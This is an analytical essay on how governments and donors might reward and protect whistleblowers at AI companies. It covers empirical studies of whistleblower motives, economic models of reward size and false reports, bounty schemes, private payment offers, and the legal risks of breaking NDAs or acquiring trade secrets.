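They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on most cases, reading interviews and press coverage, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing. They could record several motives for one person. Where the evidence was thin, they marked a motive as unclear, so many of their figures are minimums or ranges.

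| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Retaliation | 57% to 67% |
| Damage to the whistleblower's career | 43% to 57% |
| Benefit to the whistleblower's career | 17% to 30% |

The financial motives include money from outside and career gains that an employer might offer. Money may have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, the outside analyst who told the SEC that Bernard Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme.

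Whistleblowers have an interest in sounding principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case and by looking at colleagues who knew the same facts and stayed silent. They still recorded a moral motive in 26 of the 30 cases and marked the other four as unclear. That motive can explain why the whistleblowers spoke only if their silent colleagues lacked it, and the published data don't cover those colleagues.

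Of the four people who used a procedure that could have paid them, only three used one that offers awards. They sued under the False Claims Act, and two of them succeeded. The fourth, former Boeing quality manager John Barnett, had filed a retaliation complaint, which can bring compensation but not an award.

### Why these cases cannot show that rewards work

To find out whether awards lead people to disclose, a researcher would need to compare the disclosure rates of insiders who could earn one and similar insiders who could not. All 30 cases in this sample involve people who spoke up, so they can't show whether awards had this effect. If 27% of the people who stayed silent also stood to gain financially by talking, money would seem to have made no difference. If only 5% of them did, it would seem to have mattered a great deal.

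For the same reason, the small number of financial motives is not evidence against awards, since awards were available to few of these people. Beri and Baker acknowledge the problem and say they would ideally have included failed disclosures and wrongdoing that nobody reported. They took notes on colleagues who stayed silent, but found the notes too sparse and imprecise to release.

Using famous cases distorts the sample in other ways. In half of the 30 cases, the whistleblower first reported outside their organisation, whereas most SEC whistleblowers apparently tried their employer first. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, probably because a named hero makes a better news story. 43% of the cases concerned government bodies, whose staff have no equity to lose.

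Beri and Baker cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who could all earn money under the False Claims Act but named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons for suing. This suggests that people can act on conscience even when a reward is available, but it does not show how many of them would have sued without one.

### What the office would do

The study's ten recommendations amount to the following:

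- pay whistleblowers a large share of the sanction, and set sanctions high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law;
- ban retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence;
- accept anonymous tips, and guard the office's computers against anyone trying to identify the senders;
- hire enough people to sort the tips properly;
- publicise the office, show that it gets results, and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

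Beri and Baker would start from the SEC's range of 10% to 30% of the sanction and probably go higher, because AI staff may be giving up very lucrative careers. They might pay auditors less, since auditors already have reasons to find and report problems. They advise governments not to introduce very large awards all at once, because AI companies might cite a generous programme as a reason to refuse audits.

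Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. Their own paper adds evidence on motives, which supports their advice on protection fairly well, because retaliation was common and at least 43% of the whistleblowers had feared it. But the 30 cases don't show whether a reward of 30% of a fine is enough, and Beri and Baker too rely on economic theory for that.

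### Givati's model of the best reward

The theory they rely on comes mainly from the legal economist Yehonatan Givati. His *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016) models an employer who decides whether to break the law and an employee who decides whether to report it. An employee who reports can lose friends, peace of mind or future jobs. The employee can also accuse an honest employer, and some false accusations succeed. The government chooses the reward that leaves society best off.

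Givati finds that the more reporting harms the employee, the larger the reward the government has to offer, because otherwise the employee stays silent and the employer breaks the law. But past a certain point the best reward drops to zero, because whistleblowing harms the people who do it so much that society is better off tolerating the violation. Likewise, a moderate risk of false reports calls for a larger reward, and a very high risk calls for none.

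Beri and Baker use only the first half of this result. They argue that awards should be large because AI insiders lose a lot by whistleblowing. In Givati's model, a very large loss can also be a reason to pay nothing. Their conclusion holds only if the violation would do enough harm to justify even a ruinous loss to the person who reports it. That is plausible if a company is about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but much less plausible if the company filed an incident report two days late.

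Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, applied a model of this kind to the SEC and the tax authority. He concluded that the reward should depend on what the violator gains, what the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting, and how likely a report is to succeed. Under this model, a lesser offence may call for a larger reward, because the law often sets a low fine for it, and a low fine deters a company only if someone is almost sure to report. This fits AI safety law fairly well, since its fines are small compared with what a company could gain by releasing a model first.

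Givati also suggests paying a young start-up employee more than a car worker close to retirement for the same information, since the young employee has more of a career to lose. He says the SEC and tax rules ignore all three of his factors. This is slightly unfair to the SEC, which can raise an award for unusual hardship, though it still starts from the fine and then adjusts for the whistleblower's losses.

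### Why the motive matters

*An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, by Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur (2009), examines how a regulator should treat whistleblowers who receive no reward. According to Givati's summary, it considers people who want to clear their conscience, do what is best for society, or punish their employer. The paper found that the best policy depends on the whistleblower's motive. In general, the regulator should neither impose the largest possible penalty nor pursue every complaint, even when pursuit costs nothing.

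An AI office might run into this problem. A researcher who wants a clear conscience may report a weak test whatever the office does next. One who wants to prevent harm may keep quiet if he thinks the office will ignore him, or if he expects a penalty so harsh that it would shut down useful work. One who is angry about a missed promotion becomes more eager to report as the penalty grows.

Beri and Baker cite Heyes and Kapur to explain why data on motives are worth collecting. But Beri and Baker group the first two people under "moral", though a regulator might have to treat them differently, and at least a third of the whistleblowers they studied also had a grudge. We therefore can't tell from their data which of Heyes and Kapur's policies would suit AI insiders.

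### An insider's calculation

A simple calculation shows why the size of the fine matters so much. The numbers are illustrative. An insider reports if

p × s × F + m ≥ q × L

where

- p is the chance that the report leads to a sanction;
- s is the share of the fine paid as an award;
- F is the fine;
- m is the value, in money, that the insider places on doing the right thing;
- q is the chance of suffering a loss for reporting;
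- L is the size of that loss.

Suppose a report has a 10% chance of leading to a fine of $1 million, the most California can seek for a single violation. The insider would receive 30% of the fine as an award. Suppose also that the insider has a 60% chance of losing $2 million, about what Daniel Kokotajlo thought he was risking. The expected award is 0.1 × 0.3 × $1 million, or $30,000. The expected loss is 0.6 × $2 million, or $1.2 million.

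An insider who cared only about money would not report unless the fine were at least $40 million, because 3% of $40 million is $1.2 million. Raising the award share would not be enough at current fines, because even if the government paid the insider the entire $1 million, the expected award would be $100,000.

With a $1 million fine, the insider reports only if doing the right thing is worth at least $1.17 million to her. Without an award, it would have to be worth at least $1.2 million. The award therefore changes the decision only for insiders who value doing the right thing within that narrow range.

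The next table changes the inputs and shows how large the fine would then have to be.

| Change to the example | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| None | $40 million |
| Award share of 50% instead of 30% | $24 million |
| 50% chance of a sanction instead of 10% | $8 million |
| Possible loss of $400,000 instead of $2 million | $8 million |
| 10% chance of loss instead of 60% | $6.7 million |
| Insider values doing right at $1 million instead of nothing | $6.7 million |
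| 50% chance of a sanction and 10% chance of loss | $1.3 million |

In this table, a larger share, the change Beri and Baker discuss most, helps much less than their advice on staffing and protection. If the office acted on half of the true tips it received and protection cut the chance of loss to 10%, the necessary fine would be close to what state laws already allow.

The example is probably too optimistic about the award. It ignores the lawyer's cut of about 30%, which would raise the fine needed for the insider to break even to about $57 million. She may also lose her job this year and not receive the award for five years. And most people would refuse a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of winning $12 million and a six-in-ten chance of losing $2 million, even though the expected gain equals the expected loss.

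The chance of a sanction also depends on politics. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Debevoise, describes reduced enforcement by the SEC and the Justice Department and lower whistleblower awards, but says regulators still prioritize conduct involving AI. If the chance of a sanction fell from 10% to 5%, the fine would have to be $80 million.

Some insiders have far more than $2 million at stake. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. For someone with a 60% chance of losing that much, the fine in the first example would have to be $2 billion. No realistic award will persuade such a person who isn't motivated mainly by conscience. A tester with little equity is a more promising source, and may know just as much about the test.

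The formula also treats m as fixed, but the experiments on crowding out suggest that offering money can lower it. If a $30,000 expected award lowered the value the insider places on her moral reason by $50,000, the office would do better not to offer the award.

### How false reports weaken deterrence

Some object that awards attract false tips. Beri and Baker reply that the effect on compliance depends on how many of those false tips succeed, because a company has less reason to obey the law if it may be punished even when it does.

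The model described earlier, from *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* by Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, shows how this works. Suppose an AI company could save $25 million by skipping a required safety test, and the fine for skipping it is $40 million. If the company skips the test, an insider will report it, and the authorities will reach the right verdict 80% of the time. The expected fine is therefore $32 million, which is more than the company would save, so it runs the test.

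Now suppose that insiders report the company whether or not it runs the test, because they want the award, and that the authorities wrongly punish an honest company 30% of the time. The expected fine is now $12 million if the company obeys the law and still $32 million if it breaks it. Running the test therefore reduces expected fines by only $20 million, less than the $25 million the company would save by skipping it. The company skips the test and becomes less safe, even though insiders file more reports.

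*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* models the deterrent as the fine multiplied by the gap between a guilty company's chance of being punished and an innocent one's. In the example, that gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 50. The government could restore deterrence by raising the fine above $50 million or by improving its judgement. In the model, only better judgement always improves insiders' incentives. A stricter standard of proof protects innocent companies but lets more guilty ones escape punishment, and if it is strict enough, nobody reports.

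The model also gives a rule of thumb for setting the reward. In the model's simplest version, a whistleblower whose report fails pays a penalty for lying. If the reward equals that penalty plus twice the cost of retaliation, reporting pays only for someone with a better than even chance of winning. With a $200,000 penalty and the $1.2 million expected loss from the first example, the reward would be $2.6 million. This would attract insiders with strong evidence and deter those who are guessing. But it would also deter an honest insider with a 10% chance of success, so the rule works only where true reports usually succeed.

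Beri and Baker give too little weight to one harm from false tips that fail. In their model, every report gets a trial, but a real office has limited staff. They cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. Staff can miss a true tip among thousands of worthless ones, which lowers p for honest insiders even if no innocent company ever pays a fine.

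The chance of punishing an innocent company could be high in AI safety, because people can honestly disagree about what terms such as "adequate testing" mean. An office could reduce this risk by rerunning a disputed test itself. This would cost money and require access to the model, but it would be a better check than deciding which expert is more convincing.

### Why the reward should stay below the fine

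Beri and Baker's one firm limit is that the reward must be smaller than the sanction. Otherwise a company and an employee could make money together by breaking the law. If the fine were $1 million and the reward $1.5 million, the employee could report the company, collect the reward, reimburse the company for the fine and split the remaining $500,000 with it.

The limit might not deter a manager who plots with an employee, because the company pays the fine. The manager might accept a $40 million loss to the company in return for half of a $12 million award. The limit therefore cannot replace rules like the SEC's against paying people who planned the violation.

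The risk of hush money is a reason to make rewards larger. In the example with the $40 million fine, a guilty company faces an expected fine of $32 million if an insider reports it. The insider's 30% award is worth $9.6 million on average, before her other costs. Both would be better off if the company paid her, say, $15 million to keep quiet. Buccirossi and his colleagues find that the reward may have to exceed the fine to beat such an offer, which the rule against collusion forbids.

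The solution is to make hush money harder to arrange. The SEC already penalises companies that use agreements to keep people from reporting, and a company that pays one insider can't be sure that another won't talk. But a company can also buy silence with a promotion or extra equity, without a written deal. Buccirossi and his colleagues conclude that governments should not make whistleblowers report internally first, because a guilty manager would then learn whom to pay.

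Very large rewards may also discourage employees from warning their employer in time to prevent an offence. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018) models this choice. In the model, employees who give a warning lose the chance of a reward but avoid the stress and stigma of exposing the offence later. When the reward exceeds a certain size, most employees stop giving warnings.

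Managers may also respond to very large rewards by hiding problems from workers. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, an article from the University of Texas business school, reports on a model in which a manager who finds a safety flaw decides whether to tell a worker who could fix it. The manager tells the worker when rewards are moderate, but has more to fear from a report when they are very large, so whistleblowing can fall because fewer workers learn of the flaw. An AI company could similarly let only a few trusted people see the results of dangerous-capability tests. These results are theoretical, and neither model shows how large a reward would be too large for an AI company, but the danger is remote with fines of $1 million.

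### Fixed awards and a separate fund

An office could instead pay a fixed sum for a confirmed report, which would remove the incentive to wait while the harm grows. *Whistle Blowing*, a paper on the economics of such rewards, argues that under percentage awards, the fear that a colleague will report first only partly offsets this incentive.

The office would save money by paying before a sanction, not by fixing the sum. If the insider had to wait for a sanction, and the chance of one was 10%, the award would have to be $12 million to balance an expected loss of $1.2 million. If the office instead paid once its own experts had confirmed the facts, and a true report had a 60% chance of getting that far, $2 million would be enough.

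A fixed award could also vary with the insider's job. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (2024) presents a model in which rewards affect whom companies hire, and those based on the worker's productivity work better than those based on what the employer gains by breaking the law. An office might use salary as a rough measure of productivity and set the award at, for example, four years' salary. This would be closer to what insiders lose than a percentage of a fine, though it would not cover most of the equity they lose.

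There is little precedent for separating awards from fines. Engstrom noted in *Whither Whistleblowing?* that American award programmes had stayed within procurement, securities and tax fraud, despite calls to extend them to workplace safety and pollution. Congress has since added one for car safety, and in 2021 the US road safety regulator paid a former Hyundai engineer more than $24 million under it. This is a useful example for AI because it rewarded a warning about physical danger. But the payment was still a percentage of the penalties, and it depended on the carmaker having broken a law.

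A fund with its own income could pay for reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. A levy of 0.01% on AI companies with combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $10 million a year, enough for five awards of $2 million but not for the staff to assess reports. If the office wrongly believed a report, the fund would lose money but the company would not pay a fine, so the mistake would weaken deterrence less than a wrongful fine would.

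Collusion becomes easier when there is no fine, because any reward then exceeds the penalty. Two employees could set up a badly designed test, let one of them report it and share the $2 million. The office would have to exclude anyone who helped create the danger and make fraud against the fund a crime. It would also need a standard for which dangers deserve payment. One candidate is the "substantial and specific danger" in the proposed federal whistleblower law, but judges apply that phrase to decide whether an employer may punish someone, whereas the office would use it to award millions of dollars.

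The fund would be useful only if someone could act on the information it bought. For example, a regulator could ask for another test, or a board could delay a release. Even a well-run fund would not itself punish the company.

### Fine-insured bounties

In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests a much more radical change, replacing police and prosecutors with competing bounty hunters. Everyone would have to carry insurance against being found guilty of a crime, and courts would punish nearly all crimes with fines. A hunter who collected evidence and proved a case in court would receive a bounty, and the offender's insurer would pay the fine.

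The government would set both amounts. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson would set the fine by dividing the social harm of an offence by the chance of catching it, then adding the cost of enforcement. Suppose that skipping a safety test raises the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by 0.1 percentage points, for an expected harm of $10 million. If hunters catch one such offence in four, the fine should be $40 million before enforcement costs. This happens to be the fine that the purely self-interested insider needed in the first example.

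The insurance is meant to ensure that offenders can pay their fines. A start-up with $5 million in the bank can't pay a $40 million fine, and a whistleblower entitled to 30% of what the government collects would get $1.5 million at most. An insurer could pay the full fine. It would also charge careless companies more and might refuse to cover them. *The Forward*, published by Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes the idea for catastrophic risks, compares this with aviation, where insurers have long refused to cover airlines that do not meet strict maintenance and training standards.

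The comparison with aviation makes the idea look better than it is, because aviation insurers can learn from a long record of accidents, while AI insurers would have almost no record of the disasters that the fines are meant to prevent. California also bars insurers from covering losses that a customer causes wilfully, and that rule may apply when a manager knowingly skips a required test.

Hanson's formula gives fines far too large to impose when the possible harm is human extinction. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* multiplies 8.2 billion people by $10 million a life and by a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which gives $82 billion. The formula then divides by the chance of detection, so if hunters caught one offence in ten, the fine would be $820 billion. The author accepts this problem and suggests fines of about $1 million that hunters could claim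 repeatedly, perhaps for each person and each day. Fifty people working for thirty days would then owe a total of $1.5 billion.

That version is meant to stop frontier AI research altogether. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *fine insured bounties as ai deterrent*, has the same aim. It describes a scenario in which Arkansas fines anyone who advances AI $1,000 and gives the money to whoever reported them. Its author called it a "hare-brained scheme". A scheme aimed at unsafe practices would be harder to run, because a bounty hunter would have to prove that the work was done unsafely, not just that it was done.

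The most serious weakness, which Hanson himself identifies, is that the hunter and the insurer can both gain by settling in secret. If the fine is $40 million and the bounty $12 million, for example, a secret settlement of $20 million leaves both better off. This is the hush-money problem again, with a professional on each side. Hanson lists some obstacles to such deals, such as the hunter's ability to keep coming back for more, but concludes that the law would have to ban the deals and restrict most contact between hunters and insurers. A hunter who saw an offence coming could then no longer sell the insurer a warning, and might wait for the offence to happen. That is a serious drawback in AI safety, where the whole point is to act before a dangerous model gets out.

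A short story on the Extinction Bounties website illustrates the problem, apparently unintentionally. Before production begins, an insurer buys documents showing that an agricultural start-up has prepared its site carelessly. It uses them to set its prices and doesn't tell the public. After the start-up fails, the insurer is rumoured to have secretly sold the evidence back to the founder for much more than it paid.

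In *Expand Bounty Hunting*, Hanson favours keeping bounties close to fines, which would leave less room for secret deals, though he notes that high fines and low bounties make deterrence cheaper. He also proposes raising the bounty over time, so that hard cases eventually attract a hunter. This makes sense for a detective starting from nothing, but it would reward an insider who already has proof for delaying disclosure.

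A $12 million bounty with a 10% chance of success would just offset the insider's expected loss of $1.2 million. But the bounty goes to whoever pays to prove the case in court, which will usually be a professional firm. The insider would more likely sell her information to that firm for part of the bounty, and rival firms would have a strong incentive to bid for her employer's internal documents. Hanson writes that he is unsure how his system should handle privacy and property rights in evidence. A legislature would have to settle how those rights apply to an AI company's test logs and model designs before bounty hunters began making offers.

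## Private offers to cover what an insider loses

In 2024, after the Right to Warn letter, someone on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and time) suggested that donors pay insiders to break their NDAs. The proposer argued that breaking an NDA seldom leads to prison, but the insider may owe damages, need expensive lawyers and struggle to find another job. If donors offered enough to cover those losses, they could in effect buy the information. The proposer had other large technology companies in mind as well as AI developers.

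Donors could pay for warnings about dangerous but legal conduct, which government awards do not cover. But they would be paying people to break contracts. The first people to object in the replies questioned whether the information would be worth the money.

### Judging a secret before buying it

One commenter expected donors to overpay because secrets are intriguing, even when revealing them would change nothing. A million dollars spent on one disclosure could instead employ several safety researchers for a year. A donor cannot tell which is the better use of the money without knowing what the insider knows, but an insider who explains it has given away what she was selling. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962.

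Someone who replied to the commenter suggested that the insider first describe the information in broad terms to trusted experts such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the prominent AI researchers who had endorsed the letter. The experts, perhaps after signing an NDA of their own, would then tell donors whether the information was worth paying for.

This would not work well as described. The insider breaks her NDA by talking to the expert, before any donor has agreed to pay her, and a second NDA doesn't help because her employer has not consented to the conversation. A broad description is also hard to check. If she says "Managers hid a failed test", the expert can't tell whether that is true, exaggerated or invented without asking for the test log, which is confidential.

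A lawyer could preview the evidence more safely. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide to financial help, notes that an insider's lawyer can consult technical experts under legal privilege, which helps to keep their communications from an opponent. With the insider's consent, the lawyer could tell a donor only that the case deserved support. The donor would have to trust that judgement without seeing the evidence, as donors to legal charities usually do.

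### Waiting for an offer

The commenter who doubted the value of the information also worried that insiders would delay disclosures until someone promised them money. They preferred to help people after they had spoken, and hoped that anyone with truly important information would accept the personal losses. The person who suggested the preview replied that relying on this hope was a poor strategy, and that most people would be too frightened to count on help that might never come.

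Both have a point, but a donor can reduce the delay by publishing fixed terms. If every insider who meets the conditions gets the same share of her losses, she gains nothing by holding out for a better offer. Negotiating separately with each insider would reward the ones who waited. Announcing that a fund will open next year would also give anyone with something to report a reason to keep quiet until then.

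### Half the loss, or a yearly prize

Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement inspired two other suggestions in 2024. One was to pay whistleblowers half of what they lose. The other was an annual prize of perhaps $100,000 for someone who had made a personal sacrifice in AI to keep their integrity. Judges known for their integrity would choose the winner, and investigators would check the candidate's record until the judges were at least 90% confident they would still endorse the choice in ten years.

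A promise to cover losses would matter much more than the prize to someone still deciding whether to disclose. The insider in the earlier calculation has a 60% chance of losing $2 million, so a promise to cover half would cut her expected loss from $1.2 million to $600,000. If ten people had an equal chance of winning the prize in a given year, its expected value to each would be $10,000.

The prize is much cheaper, though. A donor who promised to match half the losses of ten such insiders would expect to pay $6 million and would need $10 million in reserve in case all ten lost their equity. The person who suggested matching thought it could be good value, guessing that safety-minded foundations would pay $1 million to $10 million to place one person of integrity inside OpenAI. Little evidence supports that guess. A better argument for paying half is that the insider still gives up a lot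 of money, which gives colleagues and journalists some reason to believe she is sincere.

A prize is also legally safer than a promise, though the insider has no right to it. At least one private foundation already gives money this way outside AI. According to Grantable's *Roach Maxam Family Foundation*, the foundation rewards people who expose workplace wrongdoing, but only if a whistleblower protection group represents them.

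A promise made beforehand gives the insider some assurance, but perhaps less than she thinks. American courts generally won't enforce a promise to pay someone for breaking a contract with a third party. If a donor offered $1 million for confidential files, received them and then refused to pay, he would probably have a good defence if the insider sued.

### The $3.6 million promise to a Herbalife insider

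In 2013 the hedge fund manager William Ackman made a promise much like the one proposed for AI. He had bet $1 billion that shares in Herbalife would fall, and he was publicly calling the company, which sells nutrition products through networks of distributors, a fraud. Giovanni Bohorquez, a former Herbalife executive, hesitated to speak out because he feared that nobody would hire him afterwards. Ackman then promised him up to $3.6 million if he lost his new job at a chain of laundromats because of his whistleblowing, according to *Fund manager Ackman promised Herbalife whistleblower as much as $3.6 million* (Hosenball and Bartz, 2014).

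Ross and Mosk's *Bill Ackman's Secret $$ Deal for Herbalife Whistleblower* reports that Ackman's firm, Pershing Square, would pay Bohorquez up to $250,000 a year for ten years, with a 5% rise each year. If he found a job that paid less than $250,000, the firm would make up the difference. He would get another $500,000 if he missed out on possible share offerings by the laundromat company. He had to look for work and tell the truth about Herbalife to the media and the government.

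Bohorquez did lose the job, which he blamed on the stress of being a whistleblower, and he had received $80,000 by April 2014. If Ackman's account is right, this is a rare case of a private promise persuading an insider to speak. But Ackman had an interest in telling it that way, because it made the payments look like help for a frightened man.

The secrecy of the deal then damaged Bohorquez's credibility. The contract required both sides to keep it confidential. In an ABC News interview that Ackman's public relations team had helped arrange, Bohorquez said "I'm not getting a benefit" beyond travel and legal costs. He later argued that this was true because he had not yet claimed any money. Herbalife seized on the omission and described the deal as a contract to pay someone "to make accusations". The money was compensation for losing his job, but viewers who had heard him deny any benefit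 had little reason to accept that distinction.

Pershing Square (2014) replied that it had told ABC News about the arrangement and given the network a copy of the agreement. Ross and Mosk say Bohorquez's lawyer revealed the arrangement only in March, months after the interview. In 2016 Herbalife paid $200 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived people about what they could earn. The settlement doesn't show whether Bohorquez's information contributed.

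Ackman also stood to make a fortune if people believed the allegations. A safety charity would not have that conflict, but an AI company would look for a similar one, such as a donor who owns shares in a rival. The payer's identity and the terms should therefore be public before the insider gives an interview, or at least known to the journalist. Herbst-Bayliss reported in *Ackman to pay Herbalife whistleblowers' legal fees, not lost pay* that Pershing Square offered its other Herbalife whistleblowers a much narrower deal. It covered legal fees and damages if Herbalife sued them, but not lost wages.

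### The legal defence funds that exist

AI insiders can already apply for this narrower kind of help. AIWI lists three organisations that offer free legal advice and grants. LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology), which the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, runs a fund for AI safety whistleblowers. The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers in many industries since 2017. Psst.org focuses on technology workers and had five employees when Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* described it.

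| Fund | Where it helps | Legal costs | Living costs | Lost equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | US legal matters | Yes | No | Not listed |
| Psst.org | Worldwide | Yes, with limits on outside lawyers | Yes, during proceedings | Not listed |
| The Signals Network | Worldwide | Yes | Yes, but not long term | Not listed |

Each organisation decides case by case whether to help and how much to give. LASST does not require whistleblowers to prove financial need, according to AIWI's *LASST*. It can pay for advice before a disclosure, responses to subpoenas, retaliation suits and technical experts who assist the lawyers. It prefers to pay after the insider has incurred the costs, but it can make exceptions. The Signals Network may consider an applicant's assets, but it prefers to fund costs in advance and can process an application in a day or two, according to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower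 Protection Fund (WPF)*. Getting money quickly and in advance may matter more than the size of the grant to someone who has to hire a lawyer this week.

AIWI puts legal fees in retaliation cases at roughly $20,000 to $200,000. A fund that covered these fees in full would remove a serious obstacle but leave an insider like Kokotajlo exposed to a loss ten times as large. AIWI gives no amounts for past grants. The Signals Network helps dozens of whistleblowers a year across all its fields, but it isn't clear how many work in AI. LASST's fund may be inactive. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last modified in April 2026, marks it as inactive, while AIWI's guide, last changed in November 2025, lists it as available. An insider would need to check before counting on it.

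LASST tells applicants to leave anything that might breach an employer's confidentiality out of their first message, and The Signals Network asks them not to send any documents. According to AIWI's *Psst.org*, Psst.org takes details through an encrypted system that only its legal team can read, and can match workers at different desks or companies who have similar concerns. All three organisations refuse to support unlawful activity, so none of them matches the fund in the 2024 proposal, which would have paid people to break their NDAs.

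### When the company sues the insider

Breaking an NDA is a breach of contract, and the employer can sue for any resulting loss. That loss can be hard to calculate when the harm comes from embarrassing but true information. The employer can also ask a judge to order the insider to stop talking and return any documents. Defending the suit is expensive even if the employer wins little.

Tesla sued Martin Tripp, a technician at its battery factory in Nevada, in 2018. Two years later he agreed to pay $400,000 for telling reporters about production delays, according to Burnson (2020), in *Ex-Tesla employee who tussled with Elon Musk must pay up*. Law360's *Ex Worker To Pay 400K To End Tesla Saboteur Feud* (2020) reported that under the settlement he did not contest that he had broken his employee agreement, federal and state trade secret law, and Nevada's computer crime law. He also owed a $25,000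 sanction the court had imposed earlier.

Cable Car Capital, an investment firm betting against Tesla's shares, funded Tripp's counterclaims. Tripp said that all the money went directly to his lawyers, who told him not to discuss it, according to Law Commentary's *Former Tesla employee to pay $400,000 to end lawsuit*. The settlement made the funding public, and Tripp tried to raise $30,000 online towards the sanction. Funding for legal fees doesn't necessarily cover a judgment, so a donor should say which of the two the offer covers.

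### When the payer induces the breach

The company can also sue the donor for inducing a breach of contract, which lawyers usually call tortious interference. It generally has to show that the donor knew about the NDA and deliberately caused the insider to break it, and that the breach harmed the company.

CBS faced this threat in 1995, when *60 Minutes* interviewed Jeffrey Wigand, the former research chief of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. CBS had already paid him $12,000 as a consultant on an earlier story and promised to cover him against a libel suit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attorney Softens Criticism of CBS Over Tobacco Story* (1995). His lawyer then asked CBS to also cover his liability for breaking his confidentiality agreement. CBS withheld the interview, fearing a claim for billions of dollars. After a newspaper published the substance of the interview, CBS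 agreed to cover that liability too and broadcast the interview in early 1996. By then Brown & Williamson had sued Wigand, alleging that he had violated the agreement, the Los Angeles Times' *Whistle-Blower Files Suit Against Tobacco Company* reported.

The media lawyer Victor Kovner at first criticised CBS for giving in, but softened his criticism when he learned of the fee and the libel promise. In a later Frontline interview, *Victor Kovner*, he said that a journalist who knows about an NDA may still ask the person bound by it to talk. He thought that paying the person to break it would give the employer grounds to sue. He found a promise to cover the source's liability harder to judge and knew of few precedents.

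Another media lawyer was more confident that CBS would have won. Goodale (1995), in *‘60 Minutes’ v. CBS and Vice Versa*, applied New York's test, under which the employer normally has to prove that the interference was improper. A court weighs seven factors:

- what the accused party did;
- its motive;
- the employer's interests;
- the interests the accused party was trying to advance;
- society's interest in free action and in contracts;
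- how directly the conduct led to the breach;
- how the parties were related.

Goodale thought the public interest in true information about tobacco would decide the case. But he assumed that the information was not a trade secret and that the fee was for an earlier story. He conceded that paying for this story might have weighed heavily against CBS.

If a donor offered an AI insider $1 million for her files, the donor's motive would count in its favour if the aim really was public safety, but its conduct and the directness of the interference would count against it. Unless it published, the donor also couldn't claim to be gathering news, as a news organisation could. The donor's position is probably worse in California, where courts usually treat deliberately causing the breach of a binding contract as wrongful in itself and expect the defendant to justify it.

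### Buying a trade secret

A payer can be liable for acquiring a trade secret, even without publishing it. Under the U.S. Code (2021), a person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by "improper means". Those include theft, bribery, breaking a duty of secrecy and inducing another person to break one. A donor who pays an employee for a confidential model design may therefore meet this definition. Passing the design to an outside safety group may be a second misappropriation, and the group could be liable too if it knows where the design came from.

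In a civil suit, the owner can ask for a court order against further use and for compensation covering its losses and whatever the other side unfairly gained. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can also award the owner's legal fees and additional damages of up to twice that compensation. A company that lost $5 million could then win $15 million plus fees. A wealthy donor is a more attractive defendant than a dismissed employee. Buyers of taken material can also face criminal charges in some circumstances.

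Plenty of evidence about safety is not a trade secret. A competitor would probably gain little from learning that managers cut a test from four weeks to four days, but might gain a lot from the prompts and tools used in the test. Removing the technical details lowers the risk under trade secret law, but the insider's NDA may still cover what is left.

### When a court won't enforce an NDA

Judges sometimes refuse to enforce a promise of secrecy because enforcing it would harm the public more than breaking it would harm the company. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), the owners of an oil well hired a firm to survey it in confidence. The survey showed that the well ran under a neighbour's land, and the firm told the neighbour. A federal appeals court rejected the owners' claim for breach of contract because keeping the secret would have concealed a wrong.

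Employees who take many documents fare worse in court. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee preparing a False Claims Act suit had copied almost 11 gigabytes of her employer's files. The appeals court that covers California ruled for the employer on its contract claim. It did not decide whether whistleblowers have a public policy defence, but said that anyone relying on one would have to show why taking the documents was reasonably necessary.

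An AI insider could argue in her defence that the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe outweighs a company's interest in secrecy. The argument is strongest when she reports a crime to the authorities and discloses no more than they need. It is much weaker when the company's conduct is legal and she is selling the files to a private donor. She also has to act before any judge has ruled on the argument, so she has little certainty that it will protect her.

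### The immunity for reports to officials and lawyers

Federal law is clearer about confidential reports. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, gives insiders immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer if they do so "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in a court filing made under seal. Wallerstein and Stabile, in *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation*, note that it has defeated claims under both state and federal law.

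The law doesn't protect a sale to a donor, because the donor is neither an official nor the insider's lawyer, and because the insider is disclosing the secret for money. It doesn't protect publishing the secret either, because publication is not confidential. It does cover reports that reach an official "indirectly", so an insider might argue that the donor was only passing the file on. That argument would be hard to make if the donor had paid for the file and kept a copy.

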